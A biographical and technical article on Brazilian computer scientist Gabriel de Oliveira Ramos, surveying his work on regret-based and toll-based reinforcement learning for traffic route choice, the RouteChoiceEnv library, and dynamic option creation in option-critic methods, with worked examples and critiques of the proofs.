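# Gabriel de Oliveira Ramos: career and research in multiagent and multi-objective reinforcement learning

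## Doctoral training at UFRGS: drivers who learn from regret

Gabriel de Oliveira Ramos is a Brazilian computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Much of his research concerns road traffic, where many drivers learn at once and each driver's travel time depends on what the others do. The main dates of his career are these:

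- 2013: a master's degree at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) in Porto Alegre, with a dissertation on electric vehicles.
- 2018: a doctorate at UFRGS, with a thesis on how drivers choose routes.
- From 2018: research at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). The Belgian directory entry, researchportal.be's *Gabriel De Oliveira Ramos*, has him in the artificial intelligence group from April to November 2018 and in the computer science department, under two overlapping memberships, until March 2023.
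- By 2023: a post at Unisinos, a university in São Leopoldo, near Porto Alegre. Thomasini, Alegre and colleagues (2023), in *RouteChoiceEnv*, a paper he co-wrote, give his address as its Graduate Program in Applied Computing.

His name appears in several forms. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as *Gabriel de Oliveira Ramos*, while most of his traffic papers use "Gabriel de O. Ramos". He is "Gabriel O. Ramos" in the listing for Ramos, Bazzan and da Silva (2019), *Regret Minimisation and System-Efficiency in Route Choice*, a summary of his thesis for a Brazilian Computer Society contest. Some indexes file him under "De Oliveira Ramos".

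### Learning to choose a route

A reinforcement learner, or agent, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and uses that number to choose better next time. Q-learning is one of the standard methods. The agent keeps a running estimate Q(a) of the value of each action a, and after taking a and receiving a reward r it replaces the estimate:

Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α r

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the newest reward moves the old estimate. In route choice, the actions are the routes from a driver's origin to the destination, and the reward is the negative of the travel time. If α is 0.5, a driver who values a route at −10 and then spends 14 minutes on it revises the value to −12.

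The agent must also sometimes try routes other than the one it currently values most, or it would never detect that they had improved. Under the usual rule, ε-greedy exploration, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated value. A single Q-learner in stable conditions will settle on the best action if it keeps trying every action indefinitely and its learning and exploration rates fall towards zero slowly enough.

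Traffic conditions change as drivers learn. Suppose ten drivers make the same trip every day and have two routes. Route A always takes 10 minutes. Route B takes as many minutes as it has drivers. A driver who takes B with two others arrives in 3 minutes and concludes that B is excellent, which is true that morning. But if the other seven learn this too and switch to B, it takes 10 minutes. Ramos, Bazzan and da Silva call the best policy in such a setting a moving target. They note that no one has a convergence guarantee for multiagent reinforcement learning that covers any number of agents and actions, so the thesis relies on the particular structure of route choice.

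If all ten drivers take B, each travels for 10 minutes. A also takes 10 minutes, so no driver can gain by changing route alone. This state is called a user equilibrium. (With so few drivers, nine on B and one on A is also a user equilibrium, because the driver on A would raise B's travel time from 9 minutes to 10 by joining it. With thousands of drivers, the difference between the two states becomes negligible.) If the drivers split evenly, the five on A take 10 minutes and the five on B take 5, for an average of 7.5. This is the system optimum, the split with the lowest average travel time. It is unstable because any driver on A could switch to B and arrive in 6 minutes.

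Both concepts go back to a 1952 paper by J. G. Wardrop. The difference between them also matters in real road networks. Ramos, Bazzan and da Silva cite a study in which drivers on such networks spent an average of 30% extra time because they lacked coordination.

### From electric cars to traffic

Ramos's advisor was Ana Bazzan, who works on multiagent systems and their use in traffic. According to *Ana Bazzan's Academic Homepage*, she took her first post at UFRGS in 1999 and led its artificial intelligence group. Before Ramos turned to traffic, the two worked on vehicle-to-grid schemes, in which owners of electric cars sell power from their batteries back to the network. Owners struggle to make money this way alone, so their cars form coalitions and sell power together. Finding the best set of coalitions is hard because the number of possibilities grows so fast that even ten cars can be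 divided into groups in 115,975 ways.

*Reduction of Coalition Structure's Search Space Based on Domain Information* (Ramos and Bazzan, 2012) used knowledge of the grid to shrink the search. A master's dissertation in the UFRGS repository, *Redução do espaço de busca de estruturas de coalizão* (2013), can be identified as Ramos's by its title, which is practically the same in English. The dissertation sets a maximum distance between any two cars in a coalition, so an algorithm can discard every grouping that exceeds it without evaluating that grouping. In the experiments this made the search faster than competing algorithms, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, and the gain grew with the number of cars and the strictness of the limit.

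Juan Burguillo Rial, of the University of Vigo in Spain, joined Ramos and Bazzan for the follow-up papers. *Self-Adapting Coalition Formation Among Electric Vehicles in Smart Grids* (Ramos, Rial and Bazzan, 2013) describes coalitions that adapt on their own. *Dynamic constrained coalition formation among electric vehicles*, a 2014 journal article by the same three, describes how the cars negotiate feasible coalitions among themselves while conditions change. The three published another article, on plug-in vehicles, in 2015.

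By then Ramos was also publishing on traffic. dblp lists a 2014 paper with Ricardo Grunitzki on learning in route choice, and two papers with Bazzan, from 2015 and 2016, on traffic assignment, the problem of working out how many drivers will use each route. In those two papers, a central program with information about the whole network searched for a solution. A third paper with Bazzan, for a 2016 workshop, contained the first sketch of a method in which each driver instead learns alone, only from their own trips.

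That method became half of the doctoral thesis. Bazzan supervised the thesis, and Bruno C. da Silva, also of the UFRGS Institute of Informatics, co-advised it. According to Ramos, Bazzan and da Silva, the examining committee passed it with distinction, an honor given to fewer than 20% of the doctoral theses defended at the institute in 2018. The other half of the thesis uses tolls to bring selfish drivers to the system optimum.

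### Regret as the thing to learn from

Regret is a way of scoring a series of decisions in hindsight. External regret, the most common version, is the difference between an agent's average reward and the average reward it would have earned by always taking the best single action. Researchers had mostly used regret to evaluate learning algorithms. In *Learning to Minimise Regret in Route Choice*, Ramos, da Silva and Bazzan (2017) used it as the signal from which each driver learns.

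A driver who took route A this morning doesn't know how long route B would have taken, and so cannot calculate external regret. Some earlier methods relied on agents having this information, which in traffic would require a central authority to broadcast the travel times of every route. External regret is also a single figure for the whole history of choices, so a driver cannot tell from it which route caused the loss.

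Ramos and colleagues get round the first obstacle with memory and the second with a new quantity, action regret, which measures how much worse one particular route is on average than the best one. Each day, every driver goes through the same steps:

1. Choose a route, at random with probability ε and otherwise the one that looks best so far.
2. Record the travel time. For each route not taken, copy forward the last time seen on it. A route never yet driven starts with its travel time on an empty road.
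3. Average the recorded times for each route over all days so far, and subtract the lowest of these averages from the average for the route just taken. The result is that route's estimated action regret.
4. Move the stored Q-value of that route towards this regret, using the Q-learning formula above with regret in place of reward.
5. Reduce the exploration rate and the learning rate. On day t they equal μ^t and λ^t, where the decay rates μ and λ are numbers slightly below 1.

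For example, a driver who has never used route B assumes that it takes 6 minutes. On three successive days, the driver takes A, then B, then A again.

| Day | Route taken | Minutes recorded for A | Minutes recorded for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 6 (assumed) |
| 2 | B | 10 (remembered) | 8 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 8 (remembered) |
| Average | | 10.67 | 7.33 |

B has the lowest average, so its action regret is 0. A's is 10.67 − 7.33, or 3.33 before rounding. With a decay rate of 0.99, the learning rate on day 3 is still about 0.97, so the new figure almost entirely replaces A's old Q-value. The three trips averaged 10 minutes, so the driver's estimated external regret is 2.67, the difference from B's average, but this number would not help the driver choose tomorrow's route.

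The driver should then prefer B, the route with the lowest regret, but the printed formulas leave the sign unclear. The update uses regret as a positive number, so a bad route ends up with a high Q-value, yet in the proofs the driver chooses the route with the highest Q-value. If the formulas were followed literally, drivers would choose their worst route. The accompanying text makes the intention clear, and either putting a minus sign in the update or choosing the lowest Q-value fixes the slip.

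But a remembered travel time can be out of date. If the driver's only trip on B had taken 15 minutes on a terrible day, the record would show 15 every day until the driver tried B again, and B's average would creep up towards 15 even if the road had cleared. Ramos and colleagues assume that a route's travel time stays roughly the same between visits. This becomes more reasonable as drivers settle into their routes, but the method still depends on drivers returning to routes they have given up on.

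### The bound and the simulations

For a driver with K routes, Ramos and colleagues derive an upper bound on average external regret after T days. It is of the order of

((K − 1) / (T K)) × ((μ^(T+1) − μ) / (μ − 1))

The formula assumes that rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and takes the worst case, in which the best route always earns 1 and all the others earn 0. The driver then loses 1 every time a random choice lands on a wrong route, which on day t has probability μ^t (K − 1)/K. The bound is the sum of these probabilities over all the days, divided by T. With three routes and a decay rate of 0.99, a driver makes about 66 wrong random choices in all, which over 10,000 days is an average regret of 0.0066. Because the total levels off as T grows, the average goes to zero.

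Low regret for every driver is nearly the same as user equilibrium. If each driver's regret is at most some small amount φ, no driver can gain more than φ by switching routes, and Ramos and colleagues call this a φ-approximate user equilibrium. Their main theorem is that the drivers converge to such an equilibrium, with φ equal to the regret bound. They describe this as the first proof of such convergence for reinforcement learners in route choice without further assumptions.

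They tested the method on three Braess networks, road layouts named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed that adding a road can make every driver slower. Each simulation had 4,200 drivers with the same origin and destination and lasted 10,000 episodes, each representing one day's trip for every driver. They ran 30 simulations per network and compared the results with standard Q-learning, in which drivers learn directly from travel times.

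| | First network | Second network | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Decay rate | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.9975 |
| Regret bound | 0.0066 | 0.0159 | 0.0342 |
| Regret, new method | 0.0006 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| Regret, standard Q-learning | 0.0077 | 0.0191 | 0.0078 |
| Closeness to equilibrium, new method | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Closeness to equilibrium, standard Q-learning | 92.9% | 92.6% | 91.7% |

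The new method cut regret by a factor of more than ten on every network, and the results varied very little from run to run. The regret figures are more direct evidence than closeness to equilibrium, which compares only the average travel time with the known equilibrium value. Staying under the bound is less impressive, because standard Q-learning also stays under it on the third network. Ramos and colleagues chose the decay rates by trying several and keeping those that came closest to equilibrium, and they don't specify whether standard Q-learning was tuned the same way.

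Ramos took this work to AAMAS 2017 in São Paulo, a leading conference on multiagent systems. In a note for the association that helped pay for the trip, he recalls presenting three papers there and calls it the most productive conference he had attended (Ramos, 2021, *Gabriel de Oliveira Ramos*).

The thesis went on to test the algorithm, by then named Regret-Minimising Q-Learning, on larger and more realistic road networks, where it came within 0.006% of the user equilibrium on average. Ramos, Bazzan and da Silva reported that its regret was 19.7% lower than that of other algorithms and its gap to equilibrium 48% smaller. On the Braess networks, the reduction in regret had averaged about 95%. But both the networks and the competing algorithms were different, so the two figures don't show whether the method performs worse on realistic networks or was compared with stronger algorithms.

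### A gap in the convergence proof

The theorem is less well supported than the simulation results. Its proof is roughly that traffic becomes more stable as random choices become rarer, while every driver keeps trying every route indefinitely. Each driver's estimates therefore become accurate, so the route that looks best is the best. From then on, the driver's regret can only fall.

The claim that exploration never ends is a problem because an exploration rate of μ^t shrinks geometrically, so the expected number of random choices is finite. The following calculation is not in the 2017 paper but uses only its formulas. At a decay rate of 0.99, a driver's expected number of random choices is 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ and so on, which adds up to 99. Divided among three routes, that is 33 random tries each, and running the simulation for a million days instead of 10,000 would add less than one. The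 settings for the second and third networks give about 40 and 57.

In an example from Ramos and colleagues, a driver needs about 738 samples of a route to estimate its average reward to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Their proof includes a formula for how many days it takes to collect a given number of samples on a route that isn't the driver's current favourite. For 738 samples, three routes and a decay rate of 0.99, the formula requires the logarithm of a negative number, which means that no number of days is enough. The current favourite gets far more visits, but the proof also requires accurate estimates for the other routes, since one of them may be the best route for the driver.

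The learning rate has the same flaw. In the tests it decays at the same speed as exploration, so on the first network it falls to about 0.00004 by day 1,000. A driver who discovers a better route after that can hardly change the stored values. The regret bound is affected too, because its derivation includes only the regret from random choices and rests on the assumption that the driver's favourite route is the best one.

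Slower decay would help only up to a point. A decay rate of about 0.9995 would give 738 random tries on each of three routes, but it would raise the regret bound at 10,000 days from 0.0066 to roughly 0.15, and exploration would still eventually stop. The proof requires an exploration rate that falls more slowly than any geometric one, such as a rate proportional to 1/t, whose sum grows without limit.

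Ramos and colleagues come close to this. They concede that their sampling argument "is not tight" and suggest, as future work, a schedule from the literature that does fall like 1/t. That schedule would meet the requirement of endless exploration, but with the constants they propose, each route would get only about nine random tries in the first 10,000 days. *Minimising Regret in Route Choice* (Ramos, 2017), his paper for the conference's doctoral consortium, also reports work on a better exploration mechanism "to ensure a sufficient number of samples for each action". The aim in both places is a tighter bound. Neither passage says that the proof fails without such a change, though the arithmetic suggests it does.

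It is unclear whether the thesis closed the gap. Its summary repeats the bound with the same decay factor, but the complete proofs are in the full text and could use a different argument. The objection therefore applies to the proof as printed in 2017.

It does not affect the simulation results, where the drivers reached very low regret with these same fading rates. This is probably because 738 samples is a worst-case requirement for measuring a route accurately, while a driver only has to rank the routes. Near equilibrium, the routes in use take almost the same time, so a driver who ranks two of them wrongly loses almost no time.

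## Research in Brussels: tolls that align selfish drivers with the common good

Ramos joined VUB's artificial intelligence lab in April 2018, the year of his doctorate, and left the lab's research group that November. His Unisinos biography lists his position there as Postdoctoral Research Fellow. The department memberships that researchportal.be lists until 2023 probably outlasted the job, since his papers from 2020 already list Unisinos as his first or only address. Flanders Innovation & Entrepreneurship, a government agency, supported his work through the SMILE-IT project (Stable MultI-agent LEarnIng for neTworks).

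Ann Nowé directs the lab. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation of the lab's work, Nowé and Manderick (2022) call it the first AI lab on the European mainland. According to a CV from the VUB AI Lab (2020), Nowé earned her doctorate at VUB in 1994 with a thesis on reinforcement learning controllers. researchportal.be's *Ann Nowe* lists her as responsible for the research group from October 2018, near the end of Ramos's time there. She co-wrote his tolling papers from 2019 on, but neither directory entry names a supervisor for him.

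Roxana Rădulescu, another researcher at the lab, was a co-author from the first Brussels paper onward. She had already published on congestion with Nowé in 2017. In a later biography printed with the talk *How Risk Attitudes and Uncertainty Impact Cooperation in Public Good Games*, she describes her project as building systems of many agents with different objectives.

### A toll that drivers calculate themselves

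In the earlier example with ten drivers and two routes, selfish drivers all take route B and travel for 10 minutes, although an even split would cut the average to 7.5 minutes. For this kind of problem, the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 to charge each driver for the delay they impose on the others, a charge known as the marginal-cost toll.

If x drivers use a road and each takes f(x) minutes, they spend x · f(x) minutes in total. One more driver raises the total by about f(x) + x · f′(x), where f′(x) is the extra time that each additional driver adds to everyone's trip. The first term is the newcomer's own travel time. The second is the delay to everyone else, which a selfish driver ignores, so the toll is

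τ = x · f′(x)

A driver doesn't know how many others are on the road. Ramos, da Silva and colleagues, in *Learning System-Efficient Equilibria in Route Choice Using Tolls*, a workshop paper from 2018, remove x from the formula for roads where travel time is a constant plus a power of the traffic, f(x) = F + p · x^β. F is the travel time on an empty road, and p and β are constants of the road. The derivative is then β · p · x^(β−1), so

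τ = x · β · p · x^(β−1) = β · p · x^β = β (f − F)

Guni Sharon and colleagues had already derived this for one standard model of road traffic, and Ramos and colleagues extended it to the whole class. In the standard model β is usually 4, so a driver who takes 12 minutes on a road that takes 10 when empty owes a toll equal to the value of 4 × 2, or 8, minutes.

In toll-based Q-learning, every driver repeats these steps each day:

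1. Choose a route by the ε-greedy rule.
2. Drive it and note the travel time f.
3. Subtract the empty-road time F and multiply by β to get the toll.
4. Add the toll to the travel time. The reward is the negative of this sum, −(f + β(f − F)).
5. Move the route's Q-value towards the reward, then lower the exploration and learning rates, as in the regret method.

If a route's roads have different values of β, the driver must calculate the toll separately for each road. One sentence in the 2018 paper describes drivers as learning from regret, but the printed algorithm uses cost directly, and the conclusion lists regret as future work.

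With tolls, a driver on B spends x minutes travelling and pays a toll of x, where x is the number of drivers on B, so the total cost is 2x. A's travel time never changes, so its toll is zero. When five drivers take each route, both routes cost 10 and nobody gains by switching. The average travel time is then 7.5 minutes, which is the system optimum. Martin Beckmann and colleagues proved in 1956 that, on any road network, the user equilibrium with marginal-cost tolls has the same average travel time as the system optimum without them.

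Still, no driver in the example is better off. Those on B save five minutes but pay a toll worth five minutes, while those on A travel for 10 minutes as before. The whole gain is the 25 minutes' worth of tolls that the road authority collects, so drivers benefit only if the authority spends the money on them or gives it back.

### Charging after the trip

Earlier schemes usually set the toll before the trip, based on past congestion. Ramos and colleagues call a toll fair if drivers pay exactly the cost they impose on others, and argue that only a toll charged after the trip meets this standard. They illustrate this with three days on the two-route network, where A's toll is always zero.

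| Day | Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Toll on B, set from the day before | Toll on B, charged after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

On day 2, everyone takes B but pays the toll for a six-driver day. On day 3, the drivers split perfectly, but those on B pay double what they should. The two tolls become equal once traffic settles, so the advantage lasts only while drivers are learning or conditions are changing.

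The drawback is that drivers choose a route without seeing its toll. Ramos and colleagues respond that a driver's Q-values come to include the tolls already paid. That works for a daily commuter, but a visitor making the trip once has no Q-values to consult. A practical advantage is that the scheme could tolerate a poor connection, because a navigation device could calculate the toll at any time after the trip.

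### How close the drivers came to the optimum

The 2018 tests covered 13 networks: eleven variants of the Braess network, a small artificial network called OW, and a model of Sioux Falls in South Dakota with 360,600 drivers. Ramos and colleagues simulated 10,000 days, ran each setting 30 times and kept the best settings for each network. They compared their toll with two other ways of making drivers consider the common good. Δ-tolling, by Sharon and colleagues, sets the toll in advance. Difference rewards are based on how much each driver's trip changes the performance of the whole system, which requires a central authority with complete knowledge of the traffic. The drivers used the same learning algorithm with all three methods, and only the reward changed.

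Measured by average travel time, the new toll achieved 99.957% of optimal performance, compared with 99.961% for Δ-tolling, 99.948% for difference rewards and 89.706% without tolls. In most cases the differences among the three methods were not statistically significant. Ramos and colleagues describe their average as slightly better than the others, but Δ-tolling's is higher in their figures. The case for their method is therefore that drivers can calculate the toll on their own and pay for the delay they actually caused, since it did not reduce congestion more than the other two methods.

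The journal version, by Ramos, da Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice*, added models of Anaheim in California and of eastern Massachusetts. It left out Δ-tolling on the ground that such schemes don't include a way for drivers to learn, although the 2018 tests had solved this by giving the toll to Q-learners. These are some of the results, as percentages of closeness to the optimum:

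| Network | Drivers | Toll-based Q-learning | Difference rewards | Q-learning without tolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Braess network | 4,200 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 78.86 |
| OW | 1,700 | 99.97 | 99.97 | 99.64 |
| Anaheim | 104,694 | 99.34 | 99.68 | 98.60 |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 65,576 | 98.43 | 97.12 | 96.12 |
| Sioux Falls | 360,600 | 99.50 | 99.39 | 98.66 |
| Average of all 15 | | 99.81 | 99.74 | 90.73 |

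The headline 9.1% average cut in congestion is the difference between 99.81 and 90.73, expressed as a share of the optimal travel time. As a share of the toll-free travel time, the average cut is about 7.8%. By either measure, most of the cut comes from the Braess networks, which researchers use because selfish driving lengthens travel times so much there. On the three networks that represent real places, tolls brought drivers only 0.7, 2.3 and 0.8 percentage points closer to the optimum. Ramos and colleagues expect a bigger benefit in practice, citing the same 30% estimate of wasted time as the thesis summary, but there is far less time to save in their own models of real places.

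They also claim a small advantage over difference rewards, but it is significant only at the 7% level, and they had set 5% as their threshold.

### What the guarantee requires

Ramos and colleagues prove that their drivers converge to the system optimum, using the convergence argument from the 2017 paper, including its doubtful claim that exploration never ends. The proof also assumes that travel times follow the formula above, that drivers know β and the empty-road time for every road they use, that all of them learn in this way, and that all value a minute and its price in money equally. The traffic model is static. It counts every car whose route includes a road, whatever the time of day, so it has no rush hour.

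In the 2020 article, Ramos and colleagues identify slow learning as a main limitation, since convergence takes longer with more routes and drivers. They add that nobody had investigated how such tolls would affect existing charges or how real drivers would respond.

### When drivers value time and money differently

Ramos, Rădulescu and Nowé began to relax the assumption of equal values in a 2019 paper. Anderson Tavares, of UFRGS, joined them for the fuller version, Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*. They give each driver a preference weight η between 0 and 1, and define the cost of a route as

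(1 − η) f + η τ

The higher a driver's η, the more they care about money relative to time. Ordinary marginal-cost tolls fail to deter drivers with a low η. With five drivers on each route, a driver with an η of 0.1 sees a cost of 5 on B and 9 on A, so all such drivers will crowd onto B whatever the effect on the others.

The solution is to charge each driver a personal toll, which depends on the preference they report:

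τ = f + (x · f′) / η

Putting this into the cost gives (1 − η) f + η f + x · f′, which simplifies to f + x · f′. Because η cancels out, drivers compare routes as if they all weighed time and money the same way, and the earlier results apply again.

The new tolls can be large. With five drivers on each route, a driver with an η of 0.8 pays 11.25 to use B and one with an η of 0.2 pays 30. Both pay 10 to use A, where the ordinary toll is zero. Ramos and colleagues show that the new toll is at most 2/η times the ordinary one, but this limit applies only to roads with enough traffic, which excludes roads like A.

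Much of the charge also seems unnecessary. A toll of x · f′ · (1 − η)/η, which is not in the paper, would make the driver's cost (1 − η)(f + x · f′). For any η below 1, this cost ranks the routes in the same order as f + x · f′, and the driver pays f + x · f′ less.

Higher tolls make refunds more important. The road authority keeps a fraction of the revenue and divides the rest equally among all drivers with the same origin and destination. An equal refund makes no route more attractive than another, so it should leave the equilibrium unchanged. If all ten drivers had an η of 0.5, those on B would pay 15 and those on A would pay 10. Refunding all the revenue would give each driver 12.50, leaving those on A, the slower route, 2.50 ahead.

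Drivers can lower their tolls by reporting a higher η than their true one. To discourage this, the system checks every 100 days how often each driver took a route that was not the best one under their reported preference. If they did so more often than random exploration would explain, they pay a penalty at least as large as the most they could have saved, and may report again.

The proof that drivers do best by reporting honestly assumes that the system detects lies. Suppose one of the five drivers on B has an η of 0.4 but reports 0.8. The toll falls from 17.50 to 11.25. Under the reported preference, both routes cost 10, so taking B looks consistent. The system can therefore miss lies that only save drivers money, though it can detect lies that send them onto the wrong routes.

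In simulations on the same 15 networks, with preferences drawn from three different distributions, the new method brought average travel times to within 0.2% of the optimum when the authority kept the money, and within 0.2% to 0.4% when it returned half. The earlier toll-based method was 0.3% above the optimum when preferences were similar and 2.0% above when they varied most. Δ-tolling did about the same. On Sioux Falls, with the most varied preferences and half the money returned, the new method was slightly worse than the earlier one, at 1.0% above the optimum compared with 0.9%. When drivers lied, travel times rose to 0.7% to 0.9% above the optimum, and the check lowered them to 0.5% or 0.6%.

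### One toll for everyone

In *Scaling Marginal Cost Tolling to Address Heterogeneity under Imperfect Information in Routing Games*, a 2025 workshop paper from Nowé's own lab, Rosseau, Turrini and colleagues, including Nowé, object to personal tolls. They cite both of the 2020 papers as examples of the approach they want to replace. They argue that people may not be able to put an exact number on their preferences, and that collecting those numbers is impractical on a large network and may invade privacy. Drivers may also think it unfair to pay different amounts for the same route. The personal tolls also fail Ramos's own 2018 test of fairness, because a driver who pays 30 for a five-minute delay is not paying exactly the cost imposed on others.

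Rosseau and colleagues replace each driver's η in the toll with a single number, μ, for everyone:

τ = f + (x · f′) / μ

A driver's cost becomes f + (η/μ) · x · f′. Drivers whose η is above μ therefore give too much weight to the delay they cause, and those below it give too little. The tolls no longer guarantee reaching the optimum, but the simulated losses were often small. On a set of Braess networks where selfish driving made travel times about 33% longer than the optimum, a μ of 2.5 reduced the excess to 12% or less. On Sioux Falls, the best μ was 0.5, the average preference, and a wide range of other values also gave better results than no tolls.

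Rosseau and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen μ can do serious harm. If everyone is on the best road and the only alternative is extremely slow, a very low μ makes the toll so high that all drivers switch to the alternative. They recommend starting with a high μ, which they describe as a small toll, and lowering it gradually.

The paper equates a μ of 2.5 with a fifth of the usual charge, but high values of μ reduce the toll by less than this because the formula still includes the full travel time f. With five drivers on B, raising μ from 0.5 to 2.5 lowers the toll from 15 to 7, and no value of μ would bring it below 5. At very high values, drivers would still pay a toll, but it would not affect their behaviour.

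Another approach is to pay drivers to take a different route. In *Dynamic incentives for efficient traffic management*, Pardo González, Vosough and colleagues (2025) used multiagent reinforcement learning to develop such a scheme, partly because road pricing is unpopular and some places, such as Finland, prohibit it. In their simulations, payments with an unlimited budget cut total travel time by 23% on average. A budget equivalent to about 6.3% of the total travel time at user equilibrium was enough for a 10% cut.

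## The faculty post and research group at Unisinos

Ramos works in the Graduate Program in Applied Computing at the Universidade do Vale do Rio dos Sinos (Unisinos), a private Jesuit university. The program offers master's and doctoral degrees. His university biography doesn't give a starting date, but he probably joined between the end of 2018, when he left the Brussels research group, and March 2020, by which time his papers listed Unisinos as his affiliation.

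The same undated Unisinos biography gives his rank as assistant professor. He signed a job advertisement in April 2025 as "Prof.", but university teachers of every rank use that title in Brazil, so it doesn't indicate a promotion. A course description from Unisinos (2025) names him as the teacher of Algorithm Analysis, a 45-hour course for master's and doctoral students. In February 2026, *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (Romio, da Silva, Melchiades et al., 2026) still gave a Unisinos address for Ramos, its fourth author.

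The advertisement was for a 34-month postdoctoral post funded by CAPES, a federal agency that supports graduate education. In it, Ramos (2025) describes a group that studies reinforcement learning, with applications in transport, healthcare and robotics. Its current work centres on options, which are skills that an agent can learn and then use as single steps in a longer plan.

### A shared library for route choice

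At Unisinos, Ramos continued his earlier research on how drivers learn routes. He worked with Lucas Alegre and Ana Bazzan of UFRGS on RouteChoiceEnv, a free software library. Thomasini and colleagues wrote it because the field had no public collection of code, which made it hard for researchers to reproduce each other's results.

Popular traffic simulators follow individual vehicles along the street, which makes them slow and hard to set up. RouteChoiceEnv only counts the drivers on each road and calculates the travel time with a formula, as Ramos's papers had done. It connects drivers and roads through PettingZoo, a standard interface for multiagent reinforcement learning, so researchers can change either the learning method or the road network without changing the other. They can then compare two methods under identical conditions by average travel time and by how the drivers spread over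 the routes.

The listed networks are the 13 from the 2018 toll tests, and the library can also load others from a public collection at UFRGS. It came with only two learning methods, Ramos's regret method and his toll method. Anyone who wants to repeat his comparisons with difference rewards or Δ-tolling would have to program those methods first.

To check the code, Thomasini and colleagues ran each method 30 times on the OW network with the original settings. The regret method scored 99.966% for closeness to the user equilibrium, against 99.975% in the original program, and the toll method scored 99.965% for closeness to the system optimum, against 99.968%. The regret learners' average travel time was 18% lower than that of drivers who chose at random. (The breakdown by route contains a slip. It covers a trip that 600 drivers make, but the counts for the regret learners add up to 642.)

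The sample program printed in the paper changes one detail of the 2017 formulas by stopping the learning rate from falling below a minimum, so drivers can still revise their estimates late in a run. That would ease one of the two problems in the 2017 convergence proof. Thomasini and colleagues don't discuss the change, and they repeat the claim that regret learners are guaranteed to reach equilibrium.

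### Options and how to create them

A driver in these models makes one decision a day. Most tasks need many decisions in a row, and the right action depends on the agent's current situation, or state. A robot that plans a walk as a series of motor voltages has to make very many choices. It makes far fewer if it can choose actions such as "move a leg" or "turn around".

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formalised such actions as options in 1999. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy that picks the actions while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. Option-critic methods learn the options and how to choose among them at the same time, but the user must set the number of options in advance. Too few options may leave the agent without a skill it needs, and too many make planning slow.

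Melchiades, Ramos and da Silva (2025), in *Dynamic Option Creation in Option-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, let the program add options as it learns. Mateus Melchiades studied at Unisinos, and Bruno C. da Silva, who had co-advised Ramos's thesis, was by then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Their method rests on the idea that an option's results vary a lot while it is still learning and then settle down. If they go on varying, the existing options probably can't handle some part of the environment. The program checks for this as follows:

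1. Pause training at regular intervals and run a batch of test episodes in which the agent always takes the action it values most.
2. For each option, add up the rewards earned under its control in each episode, and calculate the variance of these totals.
3. Keep a running sum of the variances from successive tests and fit a straight line to the recent part. A steep line means that the variance has stayed high.
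4. Multiply the slope by (e · n)^(−2/f), where n is the number of options and f counts the checks since the last new one.
5. If the result is above a threshold L, create an option.

The multiplier in step 4 prevents options from appearing in quick succession. With two options, it is about 0.03 after one check and 0.71 after ten.

A new option should cover the states that the others handle badly, so it starts with low value estimates, which discourage it from exploring, and a preference for states where the existing options' interest is low. The printed formula sets the new option's interest to minus the sum of the others', but the paper defines interest as a number between 0 and 1, so the program must rescale the result somehow. The program then trains the new option on its record of the last 50,000 episodes, using only the steps where the agent would now choose that option.

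Melchiades and colleagues tested this in a standard grid world of four rooms joined by narrow doors. The agent and its goal start each episode in random places. The agent loses 1 point for a step and 20 for passing through a door. They compared their method with Fast-Planning Option-Critic, which it builds on and which uses a fixed number of options. They ran every version 30 times and recorded how many episodes it needed to reach an average score of −26, close to the best that any version achieved.

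| Method | Options at the end | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| New method, threshold 200 | 4 | 1,153,000 |
| New method, threshold 400 | 2 | 1,101,000 |
| New method, threshold 800 | 2 | 1,078,000 |
| New method, threshold 1,000 | 2 | 1,107,000 |
| New method, threshold 1,200 | 2 or 3 | 1,172,000 |
| Fixed number | 4 | 1,186,000 |
| Fixed number | 2 | 1,236,000 |
| Fixed number | 1 | 1,289,000 |

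The best threshold needed 9% fewer episodes than the best fixed number. The worst threshold also did better, but the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. The options also made sense. In one task, one took the agent to the room with the goal, and the other reached the goal from inside that room.

The claim that the method finds the ideal number of options is harder to accept. An agent with a single fixed option ended with practically the same score as all the others (−25.86, compared with −25.85 for the new method), so the four rooms hardly require a second option. The number also depends on the threshold, which the user has to choose. In this test a poor choice only slowed learning somewhat, but Melchiades and colleagues warn that in general it could cancel the benefit. They also leave open how well the method works in highly random environments, where an option's results would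 keep varying however well it had learned. The program could then treat this noise as a sign of a missing skill.

Melchiades and colleagues presented a three-page version at AAMAS 2025. Melchiades also spent time at Ramos's former lab in Brussels, the VUB AI Lab, whose profile page *Mateus Melchiades* lists him as a visiting master's student working on options.

Agents also tend to abandon options after a step or two, which defeats the purpose of options. One remedy is a deliberation cost, a penalty for stopping an option too early. Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025) worked on making this penalty adjustable in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*. They followed it with *Flexible Deliberation Costs via Inversely Proportional Decay in the Option-Critic Architecture*, which covers a penalty that decays.

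The 2026 paper by Romio and colleagues deals with simulated robot arms that get a reward of 0 when they reach the goal and −1 at every other moment. An arm that never succeeds receives only −1 and learns nothing. An existing technique, hindsight experience replay, treats a failed attempt as if the place the arm reached had been the goal. In tasks without objects, adding this technique raised the success rate of an option-learning method from 0 to 100%.

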